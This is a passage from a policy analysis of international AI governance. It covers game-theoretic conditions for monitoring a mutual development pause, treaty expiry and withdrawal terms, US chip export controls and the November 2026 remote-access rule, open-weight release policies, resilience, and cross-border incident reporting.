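The two conditions can both hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it.

With a window of 12 months, inspectors need to make about 0.032 findings a month to deter cheating. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That chance is enough because a country gets 2.5 from complying, and cheating adds only 0.7 if it succeeds but takes away 1.5 if the country is caught. A 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out at about 2.5, so a country that cares only about the average gains nothing by cheating.

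If the country cheats anyway, monitoring at the deterrence level would still let its breakout succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring the parties would accept, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time (e^(−0.0556 × 12)). Cutting its chances to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, over three times what it gains from cooperation. Monitoring at the deterrence level therefore suits parties that calculate carefully and have the payoffs in the table, but it offers poor protection against a leader who overestimates the value of breakout. If breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the required window would rise to 12.5 months and the agreement could not start.

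### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

The length of the window depends on how quickly the weaker country could catch up. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, mostly learning from what the leader has already done. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it catches up and must rely more on its own research, so closing the six-month gap takes 12 months. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is the lead multiplied by (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the multiplier is about 2.

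During a pause, neither country's AI becomes more capable, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in the second year has more chips than one that starts on the first day, and it needs the same gain in capability.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Cooperation payoff after paying for them | Better than racing (1.0)? |
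|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The gap in capability between the two countries' models is the same as on the day they signed, so comparing the models would not reveal this change. An agreement therefore needs to provide for tracking how fast a hidden programme could catch up, as well as how far apart the declared models are.

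Several changes would move the date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
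| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the remaining chance of catastrophe by 32%. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough. The parties must be able to verify the research, but the term remains useful until verification adds about 27% to the cost of monitoring.

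Other benefits could work the same way if a country loses them when it cheats. Suppose access to chips and tested models raised each party's payoff from cooperation to 2.8 and left the other three payoffs unchanged. The critical window would fall to about 3.0 months, whereas halving the cost of monitoring lowers it only to 3.45. The benefits must reach the weaker party too. When Gan gives the leader 55% of the control both in a contested race and under cooperation, the follower has less to gain from the agreement, which then lasts only until month 10.8.

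An agreement is harder to start between countries of similar strength. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If the follower learned nothing from the leader and had half its compute, it would have to be at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to start. With a quarter of the leader's compute, it would have to be at least 4.9 months behind. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States, so whether a pause between them is feasible could depend on how many chips China has.

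### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the game's payoffs, monitoring cost and chances of catastrophe, and describes them as illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The window should still shrink under many different assumptions, because compute grows while capability stays frozen. The 18.9 figure also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that response time also shrinks, and a year's worth of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to win, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

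Even when both conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to race does worse by pausing, whatever the treaty requires. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each country also has to believe that the other will start cooperating. They could start on the same day and take small steps that inspectors can confirm, so that neither has to stop first and rely on a promise.

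Gan separately simulates the risk of a catastrophe while AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The main results assume that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, for example because the winner prevents the other from doing harm. If the follower carries on and remains dangerous, a pause accomplishes much less.

| Course of action | Chance of catastrophe if danger ends with the first to finish | Chance if the follower carries on |
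|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The difference comes from the follower, which Gan assumes learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower learned equally fast, the 94% in the second row would fall to 62%. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would be 47%. A country that expects its rival to keep developing AI after losing the race therefore has a selfish reason to share its safety research.

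The choice of assumption affects the extension to month 25.5, which relies on a 32% cut from a simulation that assumes the danger ends with the first to finish. The month 18.9 figure is unaffected because the game uses its own, milder risks.

### Answering a breach

A threat to respond deters a breakout only if the threatened country believes it. In the game, the response is to restart development, which gives the injured country 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by waiting. The threat is therefore credible, though by a fairly small margin. Restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but it also adds 0.6 in development costs and reduces the expected value of survival by 0.2.

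The threat to race if a rival cheats stops being credible when a race is dangerous enough. With an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulation, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting would be better as long as the country had any chance of surviving. A rival that knew this could cheat without fear of a response, however closely it was monitored. In that version, safety research has to continue for 6.1 months before a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

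Making AI less dangerous doesn't necessarily help sustain a pause. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development from 75% to 25%, the threat works from the first day, but a pause prevents much less harm. At the original cost of monitoring, the countries stop finding the pause worthwhile at month 0.1.

Finke lists other ways governments could respond, including sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council (where the United States and China hold vetoes), and a scheme in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. Withholding keys would be the fastest response, but it needs hardware that doesn't exist yet and wouldn't affect chips that a party had hidden. Finke therefore assumes that a great power would comply mainly to avoid damage to its reputation, which matters most if it still gains from trade with the others.

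Sanctions can reduce the amount of monitoring an agreement needs. Suppose they reduce a cheating country's payoff by 0.5 in Gan's units. The chance of detection needed for deterrence falls from 32% to 26% if sanctions apply only when inspectors catch the breakout in time, and to 9% if they also apply after a successful breakout. But negotiators shouldn't count on the 9% figure, because a country that has just gained a decisive lead is the hardest one to punish, and companies elsewhere may want to buy its technology.

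A response also has to be quick enough. Suppose a breakout begins in month 18, when the window is 7.1 months. If the agreement allows 90 days to investigate a suspicion and the injured country needs two months to restart, inspectors must notice the breakout within about two months. A one-year deadline for detection would have been just adequate on the first day of the pause but too slow by month 18. The deadlines for detecting, investigating and responding need to shorten as the pause goes on.

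Keeping chips and staff ready shortens the time needed to restart, and in Gan's example each month saved is worth about four months of agreement. But a laboratory that can restart overnight can start cheating just as quickly, so the other side has more need to inspect it.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, evidence will sometimes be unclear, and restarting a race because of a faulty meter would be terrible. When evidence is unclear, the parties should therefore begin with the gradual steps that Baker and colleagues suggest, and reserve a general restart for findings that several parties have confirmed.

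### When the limits end

Arms-control treaties usually specify how long they last and how a party can leave. According to Finke, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union was to last 15 years, with a 5-year extension if the parties agreed. Either could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The two countries' 2002 treaty, which Outlook India reproduces, lasted until the end of 2012 and let either withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

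START's 15-year term would be very long for a limit on compute, because more efficient training would make the limit less effective within a few years. An AI agreement could keep its institutions and inspection rules for that long, but would need to revise its compute limits sooner.

An AI agreement could relax or end its limits in three ways.

| Approach | What changes the limit | Main advantage | Main problem |
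|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date | Nobody can dispute whether it has arrived | The danger may not have passed |
| Review date | A decision by the parties | They can consider new evidence | They may not agree |
| Condition for lifting | Proof that a risk is under control | It follows the agreement's purpose | Parties may dispute the proof or try to manipulate it |

The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows what can happen when a treaty reaches a fixed expiry date. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) records that it entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years. The parties used its one five-year extension in 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation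 in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that Russia later offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same, and received no answer.

The approaching expiry date didn't produce a replacement treaty. The American administration wanted China in any new agreement, and China refused. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said that extending the treaty would not have been beneficial even if it had been legally possible, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). An expiry date forces parties to decide whether they still want an agreement, which is useful when they do. If they don't, the limits lapse even if both sides are still observing them.

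Finke rates a fixed time limit highly for precedent and ease of verification, but poorly for showing whether AI has become safe. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can also prepare for that day. If compute doubled every six months, they would have 64 times as much after three years, and everyone could start large training runs at once. Raising the limit in steps would make this surge less sudden.

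A short term has one advantage that Finke's ratings don't reflect. If the pause ends before a secret programme can catch up, the leader restarts while still ahead, even if inspectors have noticed nothing. In Gan's example, any first pause shorter than 12 months is short enough. A renewal at month 12 would have to be shorter than 8.61 months, and one at month 24 shorter than 5.74. Inspectors would need to check thoroughly for hidden programmes before each renewal, because an undetected cheat would otherwise get another term to catch up.

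Conditions for lifting the limits are closer to what the parties care about, but they are hard to write. None of the treaties Finke surveyed ends when specified evidence shows that its purpose has been achieved. An agreement might lift its limits once there is an AI system that skilled testers can't trick into harmful behaviour. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none of them defeated the system on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first trial would have lifted the limits too early.

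The parties could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents. That is easier to check, but a quiet year under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could stage an incident. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's preparations the most accurate kind of condition, though it is harder to verify than a date and has little precedent.

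Finke proposes imposing the limits first and working out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This lets governments act before they know exactly what safety requires. But if the agreement ends unless all the parties choose to extend it, a government that wants to race can end it by refusing. If the limits instead continued until all the parties agreed to lift them, the most cautious government would have a veto, and the others might leave in frustration. A compromise would be to continue the existing limits for a short, fixed time while the parties negotiate.

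Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's basic example. The pause in Plan A, from 2035 to 2040, is just as long and faces the same difficulty. Either plan would need cheaper monitoring, larger benefits or much slower growth in compute, and its parties would have to check well before the fifth year whether those changes were happening.

Finke recommends allowing individual countries to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, two months less than under START. A country outside the agreement might suddenly build enough computing capacity to compete, and members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The remaining countries would benefit from longer notice, which would give them more time to prepare. Four months would be enough for a remaining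 country that can restart in two months, provided that the departing country obeys the limits until the notice runs out.

A right to leave gives a government that changes its mind less reason to cheat in secret, and open withdrawal at least warns the other members. Withdrawal can still cause lasting disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some states, including the United States, still consider it bound by the treaty. Negotiators can reduce that risk by defining the events that justify leaving, such as a non-member passing an agreed amount of compute.

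### The fear of handing over the lead

Many governments object to any restraint because they expect a rival to use the delay to overtake them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers significantly, and arriving first brings more security than hurried deployment destroys.

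On the first point, Abiri cites a public ranking in which users compare different models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. These figures are old, and users' preferences are weak evidence of dangerous capabilities. The hacking tests of 2026 found a much wider gap. Still, even the longer estimates of open models' lag are in months.

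For the second point, Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries. The median time for American regulators to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the process more money and clearer deadlines. Britain's financial regulator cut authorisation times by 40% with a scheme for supervised trials. These examples show that good rules can cause less delay than bad ones, but not that they cause no delay. To show that China regulates its companies too, Abiri mentions that a Chinese security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE chatbot by about six months, but that delay is as long as the follower's entire lag in Gan's model.

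The third part of the reply is more persuasive. If rivals acquire the same capability within months, a country that dropped its safeguards to get there first gains only a brief advantage and spreads a danger that it also faces. Abiri concedes that dropping safeguards could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence.

Abiri defends regulation in general, but a pause is a much more demanding measure. Safety rules may delay a good developer only slightly, whereas a pause deliberately stops its progress. Fast diffusion also supports the case against pausing alone, because a country with a short lead can't stop for long without losing it. The leader Gan describes has 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

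Gan's simulations support a version of the objection. A domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk gets too high reduces the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75% to 65%, ignoring the follower. But when the follower is racing, the rule raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when its AI is most capable, and the less careful follower catches up. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader always devotes 5% of its compute to advancing capability and 25% to safety, the global chance falls to 41%, assuming that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

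Much of the disagreement depends on what a country could do with a temporary lead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower has gained nothing and the leader risked little by pausing. But if a lead of a few months is enough to disable a rival's defences or data centres, the fear of losing the lead is reasonable. That fear applies to a race as well, since either country could fall behind.

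## Limiting the spread of chips and models

A government that fears losing its lead can try to slow its rivals without their consent instead of pausing its own development. It can block chip sales to them, persuade friendly countries to do the same, and stop its own companies from publishing dangerous models. Such a measure stops diffusion if its targets never get the capability, delays it if they get the capability later, and redirects it if they get the capability by another route. Most measures do some of each, so a designer needs to know how long a measure will delay its targets and what other sources they will turn to.

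### How chip export controls work

American export controls matter most because American companies design most frontier chips. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Before a sale, an exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will use it for. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list of controlled items. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs at most about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

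If a control covers the item, destination, customer or use, the exporter needs a licence. Officials may review the application case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means they will almost always refuse. After the sale, a foreign owner may also need a licence to ship the chip to another country or hand it to another company in the same country.

Until November 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed a licence to supply these chips anywhere in the world to a company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there. But such a company could apparently rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based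 in China, but it was unclear whether renting out computing time counted.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau released an interim final rule on 16 November to close this route. It took effect three days later, though the public can still comment until 19 January 2027. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that will supply "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

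Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA equates this to about 750 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right because they are for different chips. A threshold of 750 chips implies 16,000 TPP each, which matches the H100, while 330 chips implies about 36,000 each, which would be a newer and faster chip.

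At the practical speed used in earlier sections, 750 H100s would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 13 months for 10²⁵ and over ten years for 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a modest model without triggering the rule, but not enough for a frontier training run. The rule adds together the computing power of sites that share resources as a single network, so splitting the work between such sites doesn't avoid it.

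Suppose a data centre in Chile buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later agrees to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator now needs an American licence, though the chips never leave the building and the original seller has no part in the deal. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences the Bureau grants.

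The rule has several other parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
- Factories that make or package advanced chips have fewer ways to show that a design from certain countries doesn't need a licence. This makes it harder for a restricted company to design its own chip and have it made elsewhere.
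- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.
- The licence requirement for data centres does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

The last exemption will be hard to check, because a customer could use the same chips to train a language model. The operator would have to know what its customer was running, which is the same problem inspectors would face under a treaty.

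The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to give it more authority. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it has not become law. According to the National Law Review, the Bureau now considers such rentals to have been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A court that agreed with the Bureau's earlier advice could strike down the rental part of the rule and leave the controls on shipping chips in place.

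### What China may buy, and how it responded

Chinese companies can also apply to buy some American chips. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and sets a separate limit on memory speed. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, exports must not delay American orders, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau's summary of the November rule lists no change to this policy.

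The 50% limit rises with sales to American customers. If they had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips could perform the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in about a month. The Bureau could refuse individual licences long before sales reached that number, but the limit alone would not prevent a frontier training run.

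The two rules could also work against each other. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the Malaysian government can inspect the data centre and the operator can end the contract. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Nobody outside China can impose such controls on chips in Shanghai without Beijing's consent. If the November rule leads Chinese companies to buy more H200s for use at home, it will have moved some of their computing power to a place where the United States has less control.

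China objected to the rule the day after its release. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report, notes that the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January, so the dispute could spread to tariffs. Both ministries also accused Washington of breaking understandings between the two leaders, days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Chip controls therefore make it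 harder to negotiate an agreement with China, even if the United States can later trade them for its cooperation.

### What the controls have achieved

The best evidence that the controls restrict supply is still a remark attributed to DeepSeek's chief that he could get only 8% of the Huawei chips he wanted. China's own industry had evidently not filled the gap. In Gan's model, a chip shortage also gives the leading country more time to respond to a breakout.

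The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from building strong models. Morrison Foerster dates the tightening of controls on AI chips to October 2022. Four years later, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind American ones on most of the tests described earlier, though they were further behind at turning known flaws into working attacks. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been without the controls. Chinese companies might have trained larger models, but they might also have put less effort into efficiency and domestic chips.

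The evidence of redirection is stronger. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened, partly to serve Chinese customers by renting out computing time. Some chips probably also reached China illegally, as the Super Micro indictment alleges. The trade figures don't separate smuggled chips from those used for rentals, and they also include ordinary local demand. The number of chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to large owners isn't a measure of smuggling either, since smaller companies own many of them.

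American policy has also changed direction several times. President Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, loosened restrictions on sales to China the following January and tightened access again in November. A Chinese company planning several years ahead has good reason to invest in domestic chips whatever Washington's current policy is. The controls can therefore delay large training runs, but probably only for a limited time. They do much less to limit the use of existing models, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

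### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Export controls redirect less demand if other suppliers apply similar ones. Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, could help bring this about. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. It said the group's purpose was to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

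Reports give different totals for the group because they count different things. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members. The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November has ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Reports that mention nine count only America's partners. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the announcement and the declaration, and VOA names the same ten countries from the State Department's announcement. The National reports that 35 countries signed a different declaration, on AI opportunity, in June.

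The signatories agree that sensitive technology and critical infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technology includes the goods, software and knowledge used to make AI chips and systems, and critical infrastructure includes ports, energy supplies and communications networks. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups. The announcement proposes five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security and resilience.

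The Pax Silica declaration does not oblige signatories to refuse any sale. It has no common list of controlled chips, no deadline, no inspections and no penalty. In its most relevant passage, the signatories reaffirm their cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each country keeps its own. Bean notes that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

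Two of the most important places in the chip industry also didn't sign the declaration: the Netherlands, home of ASML, which belongs to Pax Silica, and Taiwan, home of TSMC. Their absence doesn't prove that they disagree with it, and both can cooperate with Washington in other ways. But a designer can't assume that the declaration covers the whole supply chain.

Signing did not exempt partners from American controls either. A day later, the United States released the rule requiring licences for chips sent to Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, except for some approved companies, and disrupts Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval. Three of the nine partners therefore faced new restrictions within a week. They may want firmer promises of access before they tighten their own rules.

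For now, the declaration does not stop or delay anything. It could reduce redirection if its working groups produced matching licence rules, shared lists of suspicious buyers and joint investigations. It may also make an agreement that includes China harder to reach. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an exclusive small circle that is politicising the supply chain.

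### Choices about open-weight models

Published models spread by download, so the customs checks that can stop chips cannot stop them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have introduced a US export control on certain model weights, but the United States never enforced that control, and the November rule removed it. Governments that want to limit the spread of weights therefore have to act before publication, through domestic rules or agreements with developers.

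| Policy | What the developer does | Effect on diffusion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Publishes the weights when the model is ready | Speeds it up | Defenders get no time to prepare |
| Staged release | Gives defenders hosted access first and publishes later | Delays it, unless a rival publishes sooner | Researchers and small companies wait |
| Testing before release | Publishes only if the model passes agreed tests | Delays or stops the most dangerous releases | Tests may miss dangers or delay harmless models |
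| Restriction | Keeps weights above an agreed level of capability private | Stops one source and may redirect users to others | Users depend on a few companies |

Staged release works only if every developer with a comparable model takes part. Suppose grid operators need nine months to repair their systems after a hacking model appears, and three other developers could publish comparable models in months 4, 5 and 8. If only the fastest waits until month 9, the operators gain one month. If all three wait, the operators can finish their repairs. A rule that covers all three would therefore help much more than a voluntary promise by one company.

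The case for testing depends on nobody being able to recall released weights. Suppose publication brings benefits worth 10 units a month, and a dangerous capability would eventually cause 1,000 units of harm. A two-month test forfeits 20 units of benefits and catches the danger 80% of the time. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, the test prevents 800p units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 2.5%. If the same model ran only on the developer's servers, the developer could withdraw it after the first signs of trouble. If that limited the harm to 100 units, the test would be worthwhile only when p was above 25%. The figures are invented, but they show why a government might require tests for open-weight models that it would not require for hosted ones.

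*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against relying on restriction alone, because it moves people's use of open models to less visible places. A government that bans a model from public hosting sites, for example, doesn't remove the copies people already have. Users can run those copies on private machines or download new ones from sites abroad, and researchers and regulators will find it harder to see who uses the model and how. Careful users, such as hospitals and universities, are the most likely to obey the ban.

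This argument is strongest once the weights are public. Before then, nobody has a copy to move, and a restriction can still prevent publication, which is the only irreversible step. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports arguments both for and against restrictions. A ban on the open Chinese model that the security team used would have hurt a legitimate defender, but attackers can use the same model, and its developer can't withdraw it from them.

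A sensible policy would therefore be strict about a few first releases and lenient about models that are already widespread. Developers would test a model before publishing it, and regulators would ask whether it adds much to what people can already download. If it adds little, restricting it would mainly lead users to choose other models. If it is the first open model that can carry out a serious attack, delaying its release by a few months may prevent harm. Once the weights of a comparable model are public, governments would do better to keep the use of such models visible and pay for defences than to pursue every copy.

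### Non-proliferation and resilience

Chip controls and limits on open weights are both forms of non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Resilience means strengthening defences so that society can withstand the capability once many people have it. For the grid-hacking model, non-proliferation would involve keeping the weights private and chips scarce, while resilience would involve repairing the grid's software, adding manual controls and keeping spare equipment ready.

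Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that falling costs make it steadily harder to stop others from building them. Non-proliferation would therefore need unprecedented international coordination. They also argue that it would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have the models. In their view, a society that relied on keeping a capability secret would be badly prepared if the secret got out.

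They want defences close to where harm occurs. A request for a model's help with an email often doesn't show whether the email is marketing or part of a fraud, but an email filter can check where the email came from and where its links lead. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. Such measures help against attacks that use open, stolen or foreign models, and even against attacks that don't use AI.

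Narayanan and Kapoor concede that non-proliferation looks more attractive to someone who expects superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect it, and they think one uncontrolled project could cause a catastrophe from which nobody could recover. If they are right, stronger email filters and power grids would not help. This disagreement is mostly about what AI will become, so evidence about present-day fraud or hacking won't settle it.

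Critics can also object to relying on resilience without assuming superintelligence, because some defences take longer than others to put in place. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a power company may have to shut down equipment to install it. Protecting a population from a new disease may require a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. Resilience is a reliable policy only where defenders can finish in time, and poor countries will often take the longest.

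The two policies work better together. In the earlier example, a four-month lag left grid operators exposed for five months. A restriction that adds three months to the lag cuts the exposure to two months, and so does a programme that makes repairs three months faster. With both, the operators finish repairs a month before the weights appear. But the delay achieves nothing if governments use the restriction as a reason to postpone repairs.

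### Sharing the benefits

To bring in states that can't build frontier models, a government could offer warnings, access to models, or computing power. These offers differ in how easily the provider could stop a recipient that broke the rules.

| Offer | Can the provider withdraw it? | How it could speed diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and software repairs | No | Attackers may study a repair to find the flaw |
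| Hosted access to a tested model | Yes, immediately | Users may distil the model |
| Rented compute in a monitored data centre | Yes, but models already trained there remain | The customer may keep the models |
| Chips in the recipient's country | Hardly, once delivered | The owner may resell the chips or train forbidden models |
| Model weights | No | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |

Warnings and repairs are the best place to start, because they strengthen a state's defences even if it later leaves the agreement. Hosted access is fairly safe, but a state that can download an open model only a few months behind the best closed one won't accept heavy obligations in exchange for access to the better one. Access might be worth more if it came with training, technical support and help adapting the model to local languages and public services.

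Chips are worth more to most governments than models are. The provider could keep the chips in a monitored data centre and rent out time on them, but recipients may resent depending on a foreign supplier that can cut them off. An agreement could promise a year's notice before access ends, except after a confirmed breach. That would make the chips useful to hospitals and universities that need to plan ahead, and the provider would keep some control.

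Sharing weights carries the greatest risk. If ten governments each held a copy and each had an independent 2% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 18%. Hosted access would let governments use the model without creating those extra copies.

China would probably want looser chip controls more than anything else on this list. The United States could offer them in return for limits on training or on the release of dangerous weights. But more chips would help China catch up faster, which would shorten the response window. The United States would therefore need to tie each increase in supply to monitoring of the new chips, and start with quantities too small for a quick breakout.

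## Reporting and handling incidents across borders

Controls on chips and models can make dangerous incidents rarer, but some will still happen. In the earlier example, an electricity company's AI caused a blackout in a neighbouring country while repairing the company's own network. The neighbour has to find the cause, get the company to stop, and recover its own losses, while much of the evidence is on servers abroad. The table lists the steps the neighbour depends on, who can take each one, and who is currently required to.

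| Step | Who has the power | Who has the duty today |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | The operator, from its records; the victim, from its own systems | In the EU, developers of the riskiest models must keep track of serious incidents |
| Identify the operator | AI companies, by searching their logs; police and intelligence agencies | No company has a general duty to answer a foreign victim's questions |
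| Notify those affected | The operator or its government | The EU and some US states require reports to their own authorities |
| Contain the harm | The operator can stop its system; the victim can disconnect its own | Depends on each country's general law |
| Preserve evidence | Operator and victim, who each hold part of it | Usually nobody until an investigation or lawsuit begins |
| Compensate victims | The operator or its insurer | The operator, if a court finds it liable and can enforce the judgment |
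| Publish lessons | Operator, victim and investigators | Usually nobody |

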